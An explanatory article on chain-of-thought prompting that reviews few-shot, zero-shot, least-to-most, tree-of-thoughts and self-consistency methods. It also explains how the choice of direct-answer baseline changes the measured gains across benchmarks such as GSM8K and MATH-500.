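# Prompting language models to reason step by step: chain-of-thought, short drafts, automated prompt search, and their limits

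## What it means to elicit reasoning with a prompt

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a language model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Models answer many multi-step questions more accurately this way than when they answer immediately, even without retraining. Researchers say that such a prompt elicits reasoning, meaning that it draws on abilities the model acquired in training but would otherwise not use. Researchers developed the technique in 2021 and 2022. Developers have since trained many models to write such steps without being asked, so the same prompt now helps some models a good deal and others hardly at all.

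### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes a text, such as a question, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Software then picks one token, either the most likely one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. The model processes the longer text, including the token just added, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

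The model's output becomes part of its input, so what it has already written affects what it writes next. This can help or hurt. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that the models of the time could not correct their own mistakes, so a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable.

Writing out intermediate steps gives a language model more computation before it answers. Most language models are Transformers, which pass the text through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a token. A model that has to answer at once gets one pass through the layers, whether the problem takes two steps or twenty. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested that this limit partly explains why models failed at long calculations. If a model writes intermediate results first, it gets another pass for every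 token, and it can look up earlier results in the text instead of carrying everything in its internal activations.

Prompting does not change the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers inside the network that training has set, often many billions of them. Fine-tuning does change them. The developer continues training on a chosen set of texts, adjusting the weights until the network gives those texts a higher probability. Cobbe and colleagues did this with some 7,500 school mathematics problems and their written solutions. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it uses the model's own answers to many questions. A scoring rule rewards some of these answers, such as the correct ones, and training makes answers like them more likely.

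Both methods require access to the model's weights and change them. Prompting requires no such access and no training, so anyone can try it in seconds, even on a model that a company offers only as an online service. A prompt can supply a fact, a format or a worked method, but it affects the model only while it is in the model's input, and the model retains none of it for the next conversation.

### The basic terms

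*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of prompt. A few-shot prompt shows the model a few solved examples before the real question, while a zero-shot prompt shows none and relies on an instruction or a fixed template. Either kind can ask for a chain-of-thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In a few-shot prompt, each example includes the steps between its question and its answer, and the model continues the pattern. A zero-shot prompt can ask for the steps with a sentence such as "Let's think step by step."

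The gain from chain-of-thought is a model's accuracy with written steps minus its accuracy when it answers directly, without them, in percentage points. A model that solves 60 of 100 problems with steps and 45 without them has a gain of 15 points. Models do not always answer directly when told to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) to show no working under any circumstances, but a third of the answers were still long.

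Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain-of-thought by default. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, from 2025, are early examples. Ariel and colleagues note that by late 2026, the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reason by default and no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. These models will reason whether or not a user adds "think step by step" to a question.

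### One problem answered three ways

*Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to make the reasoning steps shorter, includes a small example. Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left. How many did Denny get?

| Way of answering | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 8 |
| Full steps (condensed here from six numbered steps) | Jason had 20 at the start. After the gift he has 12. The number given away is the difference between the two. As a subtraction: 20 − 12. The result is 8. Jason gave Denny 8 lollipops. |
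| Short draft | 20 − x = 12; x = 20 − 12 = 8 |

All three are correct. Most of the full version restates the question or introduces the next step, and only the last steps contain any arithmetic. The draft keeps the equation and leaves out the details about lollipops. To get drafts like this, Xu and colleagues asked the model to think step by step but use at most five words per step, though they did not enforce this limit.

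The contrast makes full chains look wordier than they need to be. The prompt that made chain-of-thought widely known, from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), includes the same problem as the fourth of its eight worked examples, where the reasoning takes three short sentences. The length of a chain-of-thought depends on the examples, the instruction and the model.

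A problem from Cobbe and colleagues shows why steps are useful better than the lollipop problem, which takes only one subtraction. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. A model that answers directly has to produce 6 immediately after the question. A model that writes steps can write 8 dozen, then 96 cookies, then 96 ÷ 16 = 6, and each line needs only one operation on numbers already written. Cobbe and colleagues tested the effect of writing steps on a fine-tuned model of 6 billion parameters. It solved 20.6% of such problems when it wrote out the solution first, and 5.2% when they had trained it to give only the final answer.

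### From scratchpads to prompts

Most of the early work on written steps relied on training. Researchers had trained models to produce rationales in ordinary language since at least 2017. In 2021, Nye and colleagues at MIT and Google generalized the idea with the scratchpad, a stretch of text in which the model records intermediate results before it answers. To add 29 and 57, for example, the model uses the method taught in school. It writes that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 plus 5 plus the carried 1 gives 8, so the sum is 86.

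Researchers fine-tuned models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of up to eight digits. Beyond a certain size, the models with a scratchpad learned to add, and larger ones did better on nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were not in the training data. Models of the same sizes without a scratchpad never learned the task.

One scratchpad experiment used a prompt with no further training. The prompt gave a 137-billion-parameter model four worked examples of evaluating a polynomial, with the terms computed one by one, and the model's accuracy on new polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1%. The gain was larger with fine-tuning, where a scratchpad raised the accuracy of a much smaller 8-billion-parameter model from 31.8% to 50.7%. But the prompted result showed that some of the benefit was available without changing the model's weights.

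Even then, writing out steps did not always help. When Nye and colleagues trained a model on only 374 tasks to predict the output of real Python programs, it got 10% right when it answered directly and 5% when it first wrote a line-by-line trace of the program. With more training data, writing the trace first gave better results than answering directly.

Some authors still separate scratchpads from chain-of-thought. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scratchpad as a working memory in which later steps reuse stored results, whereas a chain-of-thought only mentions its intermediate values. The two differ in format, and a tidy layout may be easier to check with a program, but both are text that the model generates and can use as input for later steps.

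Two papers from 2022 let any user try the idea. In January, Wei and colleagues at Google replaced the scratchpad's rigid notation with plain sentences, which they put into the examples of a few-shot prompt. For arithmetic, they wrote eight examples by hand. In May, Kojima and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google replaced the examples with a single sentence, "Let's think step by step". Their procedure runs the model twice. In the first run, the model continues the text after that sentence. In the second, it receives the question, the steps from the first run, and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which it completes. Both groups reported large gains on arithmetic, with models that have long been out of use.

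### The tests that recur

Claims about chain-of-thought nearly always rest on benchmarks, fixed collections of questions with known answers that a program can score. Six of them come up again and again:

- GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021, contains about 8,500 word problems in grade-school mathematics. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems with full solutions that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, put together. According to systems-analysis.ru's *MATH 500*, OpenAI researchers picked the 500 at random from the original test set and moved the other test problems into their training data.
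- BIG-Bench Hard gathers 23 tasks in logic, language, counting and everyday knowledge, or 27 if the variants of a task count separately. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, report that leading models already scored above 90%. They also point out that eight of the tasks offer only two possible answers, so guessing goes a long way.
- HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. In an example from Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, one passage identifies a singer who died shortly before an album came out, and another gives the name of the singer's earlier band.
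- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. As *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts, two experts answered every one of them correctly while most skilled non-experts failed. On the full set of 448 questions, such non-experts reached 34% with more than half an hour of web access per question, and experts reached 65%.
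- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong school students in the United States. It has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

A score means more on some of these tests than on others. A model that guesses blindly would get a quarter of GPQA Diamond questions right but almost no AIME questions. But a single AIME paper is so short that each question changes the score by almost seven points, more than many of the reported gains of one prompt over another. Four of the six tests cover only mathematics or science. BIG-Bench Hard covers a wider range, from logic and arithmetic to humour and common sense, and HotpotQA mainly tests finding and combining facts in ordinary prose.

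### The decisions a user faces

To get better answers without changing the model, a user first has to decide whether to show worked examples or only give an instruction, and what the steps in any examples should look like. To measure what the prompt added, an evaluator needs a direct answer for comparison, and has to decide how to get one from a model that may reason even when the prompt doesn't ask it to.

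Asking a model to write out its reasoning steps may improve its answers to one kind of question but not another, and on some tasks it makes them worse. Understanding why written steps change the answer helps a user guess when they are worth requesting. A reasoning model writes steps without being asked, so an extra instruction may be wasted. Each token in the steps also takes time and costs money, so even a user who benefits from them has to ask how short they can be before accuracy suffers.

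Writing prompts by hand is slow, but a prompt optimiser can automate the work by proposing, scoring and selecting prompts. Some optimisers use only the scores, while others have a language model criticise the failures in words and use that criticism to rewrite the prompt. Users should test the winning prompt on questions that weren't used in the search, because the best of many candidates may have scored highest partly by luck.

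A chain of thought may not record how the model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues chose the name because the text mimics a step-by-step thought process, and they left open what computation inside the model supports the answer.

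## Writing a prompt that elicits steps

A user who wants written steps can show the model some examples of them, as Wei and colleagues did, or simply ask for them, as Kojima and colleagues did. Later researchers built on both methods by splitting problems into parts or sampling several answers to the same question. These procedures remain more useful than the reported scores, most of which come from models of 2022 and 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

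### Showing worked examples

In a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt, the real question follows the last worked example. For comparison, Wei and colleagues kept the same questions and answers and deleted the steps.

One of Wei and colleagues' eight arithmetic examples concerns two sisters who have 32 and 42 chocolates and eat 35 of them. The written solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, subtracts 35 to get 39, and ends with "The answer is 39." The other examples end the same way, so the model tends to finish its reply in that form, which lets a program find the result. The problems are easy. Those about trees, parked cars and lollipops each take one operation, while GSM8K problems take two to eight. Wei and colleagues used the same eight examples for four word-problem tests, without tuning them beforehand. For AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, they took four examples from its training questions.

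With PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters, adding the steps raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on thousands of problems and paired with a second model to check its solutions. Smaller models gained less or got worse:

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, answers only | GSM8K, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
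| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Wei and colleagues concluded that the prompt helps only models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. The small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and they often repeated themselves or never reached an answer that a program could read. But the 62-billion-parameter PaLM gained 20 points, so the results do not show a sharp threshold at 100 billion.

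The wording of the steps mattered less than one might expect, at least in arithmetic. Three of the researchers separately wrote steps for the same eight questions, and LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with their versions. A deliberately terse version scored 11.1%, still well above the 6.5% without steps. Wording mattered more in other tasks. In one, the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after some people have flipped it and others have not. LaMDA got 99.6% right with one researcher's examples and 71.4% with another's. Two members of the team could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

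### Asking with one sentence

Kojima and colleagues put their sentence at the start of the model's reply rather than in the question. Their template has the question after "Q:" and then "A: Let's think step by step.", so the model continues an explanation that has already begun.

Without examples to copy, the model can end its explanation in any form, so the procedure needs a second call to extract the answer. The prompt for that call ends with a phrase suited to the type of question, such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is" for multiple choice. A program then keeps the first part of the completion that fits the expected format. If the model completes an arithmetic problem with "probably 375 and 376", the program records 375.

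Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of easier word problems. On GSM8K, prompting with eight solved examples instead gave 15.6% when the examples had no steps and 48.7% when they did. Starting each of those step-by-step solutions with the sentence raised accuracy to 51.5%.

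That advantage depends on choosing suitable examples. When Kojima and colleagues gave the model worked examples from a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, its accuracy on MultiArith was 27.0%, compared with 88.2% with matching arithmetic examples and 78.7% with the sentence alone. The same unsuitable examples lowered accuracy less on AQuA, which is also multiple-choice, from 39.0% with matching examples to 31.9%. The model seems to have copied the examples' answer format more than their method.

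They also compared sixteen wordings on MultiArith, including some meant to mislead the model or to have nothing to do with the question. Eight of them show the range:

| Opening of the reply | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
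| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

All nine wordings that invited reasoning beat the 17.7% baseline by at least 28 points, and none of the other seven helped by more than about one point. An opening therefore has to lead into an explanation, not just add text. The ranking near the top means less, because "Let's think step by step" beat "First," by only about eight of the 600 problems in MultiArith. Researchers have since automated much of the search for better wordings.

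Replies to the zero-shot prompt showed two typical failures. Sometimes the model reached the right answer, kept going, and changed it to a wrong one. At other times it only restated the question.

### Splitting the problem first

Few-shot chain-of-thought works less well when the question is harder than the examples. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by having the model first divide the problem into easier ones and then solve those in order, with each answer included in the next prompt.

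One of their test problems asks for the last letters of "gratified, contract, fortitude, blew", joined together. The method goes through it as follows:

1. A first prompt, with an example of how to split a list, asks the model to divide up this one. It returns growing lists: the first word, the first two words, the first three, and all four.
2. A second prompt contains two solved examples and the shortest list. The model answers "d".
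3. The program adds that list and its answer to the prompt, followed by the two-word list. The model takes the "t" from "contract" and appends it to get "dt".
4. The three-word list gives "dte" in the same way.
5. The full list should give "dtew".

Each call has to find one new letter and attach it to a string already in the prompt. An ordinary chain-of-thought would name all four letters and then join them at once, which gets harder as the list grows. Even so, the model Zhou and colleagues used, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, failed on this list, dropping the "w" in the last step and answering "dte". Most of the method's errors on this task came from losing or doubling a letter when joining.

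The examples in the prompt were lists of only two or three words. On lists of twelve words, least-to-most prompting got 74.0% right and chain-of-thought got 31.8%. To check whether least-to-most's longer prompt explained the difference, Zhou and colleagues gave chain-of-thought eight examples instead of two, but its accuracy rose only to 38.4%.

Splitting problems into smaller questions helped much less on school mathematics. For GSM8K, a single prompt with one example covered both the splitting and the solving. In the example, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The prompt first lists two smaller questions, how many Anna has and how many they have together, and then answers them with 7 and 12. Overall accuracy was 62.4%, against 60.9% for the same example without the list of questions. The split helped more on problems of five or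 more steps (45.2% against 39.1%) but did slightly worse on two-step problems.

Finding the right split often takes most of the effort. When Zhou and colleagues wrote the split by hand, the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had previously missed. They also found that examples of splitting do not carry over well between subjects. A prompt that shows how to divide a math word problem does not help with a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The method suits tasks that divide in an obvious way, as a list of words does.

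A program can also let the model try several next steps and drop the bad ones. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, tested this on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 make 24 as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). At each step, GPT-4 proposed possible operations and rated whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24, and the program kept the five best candidates. This solved 74% of 100 hard games, against 4% for chain-of-thought. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had already gone wrong at the first operation, which the method cannot undo. Tree of Thoughts needs many model calls for every question, as *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) notes.

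### Sampling several chains and voting

Self-consistency leaves the prompt alone and changes what happens afterwards. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, asked the model the same question many times, drawing tokens at random instead of always taking the likeliest, so that the chains differed. They then ignored the steps and counted the final answers. If the samples give the answers a₁, a₂, …, aₘ, the method returns the answer a with the largest count:

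count(a) = the number of samples i for which aᵢ = a

One problem in Wang and colleagues' paper describes a 60-mile bike trip with a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. PaLM's greedy chain computed 60 − 20 and answered 40. One sampled chain subtracted both distances from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct chains tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while incorrect chains tend to reach different answers.

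Voting over 40 samples per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues used the eight examples of Wei and colleagues for this result, but voting also raised accuracy with the zero-shot sentence, from 43.0% to 69.2%. They also weighted each vote by the probability that the model gave to its chain. With the probability adjusted for the chain's length, accuracy was 74.1%, almost the same as with a plain count, because the model gave its right and wrong chains similar probabilities. With the unadjusted probability, accuracy was only 59.9%.

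Suppose a question has two possible answers and we take a majority vote over five samples, where each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The vote is correct when at least three samples are. The probability that exactly k samples are correct is C(5, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ, where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of five.

| Correct samples | Chance if one sample is right 60% of the time | Chance if one sample is right 40% of the time |
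|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.6% | 23.0% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| 3 or more | 68.3% | 31.7% |

Voting strengthens whichever answer is already more common. With five samples, a majority vote turns 60% accuracy into about 68%, and 40% into about 32%. Voting works better on arithmetic problems because they have many possible wrong answers. If no two wrong samples agreed, two correct samples out of five would be enough to win, and a model that was right 40% of the time would win the vote at least 66% of the time.

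Real samples are less independent than the calculation assumes. They come from the same model reading the same question after the same prompt, so a misleading phrase is likely to cause errors in many of them at once. A model that is right 60% of the time across a whole test may also do much better on some questions than on others. Suppose that each sample is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, which still averages 60%. With two possible answers, a vote of five is right 99% of the time on the easy half and 16% on the hard half, or about 58% overall, which is slightly worse than a single sample. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, extra samples don't change the result.

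A comparison by Wang and colleagues shows indirectly that variety matters. They had LaMDA answer GSM8K questions using greedy decoding, with the prompt's examples in 40 different orders. Voting over those answers raised accuracy from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting over 40 randomly sampled chains raised it to 27.7%.

Wang and colleagues report that five or ten samples give most of the benefit. Each sample takes about as much computation as a complete answer. The share of samples that agree gives a rough measure of confidence, since accuracy on GSM8K was higher where agreement was higher, but samples can also agree because they misread the question in the same way. The method needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as a number or an option letter. Two essays with the same conclusion would count as different answers.

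### Where the answer goes and how to read it

The answer should come after the steps. Each token depends only on the text before it, so steps written after the answer cannot improve it. When Wei and colleagues put the answer first, the model did about as well as with no steps.

A program then has to find the answer in the reply. It can look for a closing phrase copied from the examples, call the model a second time as Kojima and colleagues did, or look for a marker specified in the prompt. A common marker in mathematics is \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a box around the result. If the program looks for a different format from the one in the instruction, the score can be badly distorted.

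Kojima and colleagues tested two extraction phrases, and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the choice of phrase greatly changed the measured gain from chain-of-thought. With a phrase tailored to yes-or-no answers, the model scored 12.7% without steps and 54.8% with them, a gain of 42 points. With the plain phrase "The answer is", it scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them, a loss of 2 points. A score of 12.7% is far below what guessing would give, so most of those failures probably came from replies that the program could not read as a yes or a no.

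Users and services usually cap the number of tokens in a reply, and the cap also has to leave room for the steps, which take far more tokens than a bare answer. If the cap cuts off a chain before its last line, a program that looks for a closing phrase finds nothing, and one that takes the last number in the text may record an intermediate result as the answer. Both count as wrong answers, though the model may have been one line away from the right one. A second call that asks for an answer based on whatever steps exist avoids part of the problem. Before comparing two prompts, it is worth counting the replies that hit the cap or lack the expected ending, and reading a few of them.

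### Whether examples still help

In 2022, prompting with a few worked examples was more effective than giving only an instruction. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that still held for newer open-weight models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, on the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH. All the prompts asked the model to reason step by step and box its answer, but only some included examples.

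Much of the examples' apparent advantage on GSM8K came from the scoring. Widely used evaluation software took the last number in a reply as the answer, even if the model had boxed a different one. In one case the model correctly boxed 6, but the software recorded 12. Replies to prompts with examples were more likely to end with the answer, so the software misread fewer of them. Cheng and colleagues changed the software to read the boxed answer.

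With that correction applied to every prompt, the instruction alone generally did at least as well as eight examples. They tried seven ways of choosing the examples, such as picking those with the most steps or the most varied content, and they varied the number. The few improvements on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, or about three questions out of 1,319. On the harder MATH problems, nearly every set of examples did slightly worse than none. Examples with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger Qwen model, did better than the traditional ones but rarely beat the instruction alone.

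Examples still clearly helped the weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the smallest in its family, and two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and the first Qwen. This fits the 2022 results and suggests why they apply less well to newer models. Cheng and colleagues think newer models were trained on so many step-by-step solutions that a few more in the prompt add nothing.

They go further and argue that strong models largely ignore the examples. When they replaced half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX", accuracy hardly fell in most cases. But another of their results suggests that "ignore" is too strong. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got almost the same GSM8K score with eight examples as with none, but the examples changed which questions it got wrong. It missed 91 questions under both prompts, another 92 only without examples, and another 91 only with them.

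Cheng and colleagues tested only mathematics. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) covers a wider range of tasks and compares the gain from chain-of-thought when the prompt does and doesn't include examples. The gains were similar in size, and largely the same datasets benefited. The one exception was a task of allocating people to a team, where chain-of-thought helped only when the prompt included examples. The paper attributes this to the last step, from the reasoning to the answer, which was hard to follow in the instructions and clearer in the examples.

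For a capable model and a familiar kind of problem, a sensible first prompt is an instruction to reason and a precise statement of where the answer should go. Examples are worth adding when the replies show that the model has misunderstood the procedure or the format, or when the model is small.

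## Measuring what the prompt adds

The gain from chain-of-thought is the difference between a model's score when it is prompted to reason in steps and its score when it is prompted to answer directly. Many models write out their working even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, so their direct scores already include part of the benefit being measured. Ariel and colleagues compare this to a product trial in which the control group also gets the new feature.

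One study reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that 16 had left the model free to reason in its direct answer. Some of the 16 asked for the final answer, some showed examples with answers alone, and some only posed the question. To find out how much this matters, the study measured the same gains in two ways.

### Requested and forced answers

For a requested baseline, the evaluator asks the model for the answer alone and measures its accuracy, but the model may ignore the request. For a forced baseline, the evaluator writes the start of the reply and the model continues from there. Ariel and colleagues began each reply with \boxed{, which opens the answer box, and limited the model to 16 more tokens. That is enough for a number or an option letter but leaves almost no room for written reasoning.

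In one MATH-500 problem, the task is to find what number to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. The correct answer is 3/2. With chain-of-thought, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly in 218 tokens. When the prompt asked for only the final answer, without any working, the model still explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and it reached 3/2 after 84 tokens. When its reply had to start inside the answer box, it wrote 10 × 3/2 instead of 3/2. On this question, chain-of-thought was therefore more accurate than forcing an immediate answer, but no more accurate than asking for only the final answer.

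Ariel and colleagues ran the comparison on 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, six further models of up to 675 billion, and Alibaba's commercial model Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off. The models answered questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard with chain-of-thought, with a requested answer and with a forced answer. To avoid relying on one phrasing, the team repeated everything with 24 prompt templates drawn at random from a larger bank. Some templates were drawn more than once, so each benchmark had 14 to 18 distinct ones.

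A requested answer counts as long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers, and w is the share of a model's requested answers that are long. Across the 29 models, w averaged 43% on GSM8K, 43% on MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, w ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

A long answer may contain only padding, such as a restatement of the question. Ariel and colleagues therefore had a language model check 2,525 requested answers for a step toward the answer that was not already in the question. It found such a step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short ones. So w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons. The long answers were also much more accurate than forced ones. On MATH-500, 38.0% of them were right, compared with 17.7% of forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% of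 chain-of-thought answers.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) also reports that models with a switchable reasoning mode often reason in their replies even when the mode is off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The replies showed explicit reasoning on 5% of yes-or-no questions, 46% of multiple-choice questions and almost all open-ended mathematics questions. Strictly requesting only the answer nearly eliminated explicit reasoning on yes-or-no questions, but 62% of the open-ended replies still contained it.

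Lei and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen3-32B, on the same mathematics questions rewritten in different forms. The model gave a bare answer to 62.5% of them when it only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, to 10.5% when it had four or more options, and to none when it had to produce the answer itself. A gain measured against requested answers is therefore hard to compare between a multiple-choice test and an open-ended one, even if the questions are equally difficult.

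### How the baseline changes the comparison

The models' order by gain from chain-of-thought depends on the baseline, because w varies so much. If every model reasoned equally often in its requested answers, all the gains would shrink together and their order would stay much the same. Ariel and colleagues compared which model in each pair gained more under each baseline. About one pair in five changed order: 21% on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Even among the 314 MATH-500 pairs whose gains were more than 5 points apart under either baseline, 50 changed order.

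Rewording the request can also reverse the order. Ariel and colleagues wrote four versions of the sentence that asks for the final answer. Switching between them reversed 13% of GSM8K pairs under the requested baseline and 1% under the forced baseline. With no instruction about working, nearly every requested answer on GSM8K ran long, and switching to the forced baseline reversed half of all pairs. Banning working outright lowered w to a third and the reversals to 16%. Average forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all these wordings.

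The choice of baseline can even determine whether a technique appears to help or hurt. In five-shot prompting, the model sees five questions with their answers, but no steps, before the real question. On GSM8K, this lowered accuracy by an average of 5.67 points within the requested baseline and raised it by an average of 2.87 points within the forced baseline. The examples taught the models to answer briefly, cutting w from 43.7% to 4.0%. This removed reasoning that had been raising accuracy in the requested baseline but was already absent from the forced baseline.

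This result also suggests that spontaneous reasoning does not affect all 16 published comparisons equally. Wei and colleagues, for instance, got their direct answers by showing examples without steps, which seems to suppress most of it. Studies that only asked for the answer, or gave no instruction at all, are more likely to be affected.

### Whether larger models gain more

Researchers have disagreed about which models benefit most from chain-of-thought prompting. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that it helped only large models, and Kojima and colleagues found that the gain grew with model size. Meincke and colleagues reported in 2025 that it mostly helps models that do not reason step by step unless prompted, which are often older or smaller.

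Ariel and colleagues tested the claim about size on eight series of models, each from one developer and one generation. The table gives the number of series in which the gain rose with size.

| Benchmark | Against requested answers | Against forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Model size is a poor guide to ability when models come from different developers and years, so they also compared each model's gain from chain-of-thought with the accuracy of its direct answers. On MATH-500, a model whose direct answers were 10 points more accurate than another's typically gained about 10.7 points more under the forced baseline, but only 0.3 points more under the requested one. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were 8.2 and 3.3 points. On GSM8K, the gain rose with accuracy under the forced baseline and fell under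 the requested one, though neither trend was clear on its own.

Stronger models thus seem to benefit more from written steps on the harder tests, but they also write steps without being asked, which hides much of the benefit. This would explain how the conflicting reports could all be accurate. The evidence for this explanation is weaker when ability is measured by an outside index that combines many benchmarks. Gains again rose less steeply with ability under the requested baseline, but on the two mathematics tests the difference was small enough to be due to chance. High baseline scores also limit the possible gain. Qwen4-Max got 94.9% of a GSM8K sample right with requested answers, so no prompt could have added more than about five points.

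### Converting one gain into the other

The share of long answers makes it possible to estimate the gain over requested answers from the gain over forced ones. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, F its forced accuracy and R its requested accuracy. Suppose that its long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and its short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

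R ≈ w × C + (1 − w) × F

and subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R ≈ (1 − w) × (C − F).

Ariel and colleagues call the right-hand side the corrected gain. On the 398 MATH-500 questions with numeric answers, Qwen4-Max gained 16.0 points over its forced answers, and 79% of its requested answers were long. The corrected gain is therefore 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. They observed a gain of 2.7 points over requested answers (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9), so the long answers account for most of the difference between 16.0 and 2.7.

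The model also answered 100 questions from each benchmark under all the templates:

| Qwen4-Max, 100 questions each | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced accuracy | 90.2% | 83.9% | 75.9% |
| Requested accuracy | 94.9% | 95.5% | 84.0% |
| Chain-of-thought accuracy | 96.3% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Long requested answers (w) | 76% | 76% | 39% |
| Gain over forced answers | 6.1 points | 15.0 points | 16.2 points |
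| Corrected gain | 1.5 points | 3.6 points | 9.9 points |
| Gain over requested answers | 1.4 points | 3.3 points | 8.0 points |

The 29 models form 406 pairs. On MATH-500, the correction reduced the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order from 84 to 24. On GSM8K, it reduced the number only from 83 to 48.

It failed on HotpotQA, which Ariel and colleagues had held back to test their findings. Answers there are often long names, so a reply can be long without containing any reasoning. Only 20% of replies over 16 tokens contained a reasoning step. A 64-token threshold did not help, because it missed 87% of the replies that contained one. Chain-of-thought also added little on this benchmark, so small disturbances were enough to change the models' ranking.

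Forcing an answer by starting the model's reply for it can change how accurate the model is. On MATH-500, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely showed its working when asked for only the answer, but it got 36.2% right that way and 50.7% right when its reply began inside the answer box. Lei and colleagues saw the opposite effect in four models that had to continue from "The answer is" and an open box. On yes-or-no questions, the models' accuracy was 9 points lower than with a strict request for the answer alone. Across the experiments, that request had already removed nearly all visible reasoning from yes-or-no answers, so something else about starting the reply must have lowered accuracy.

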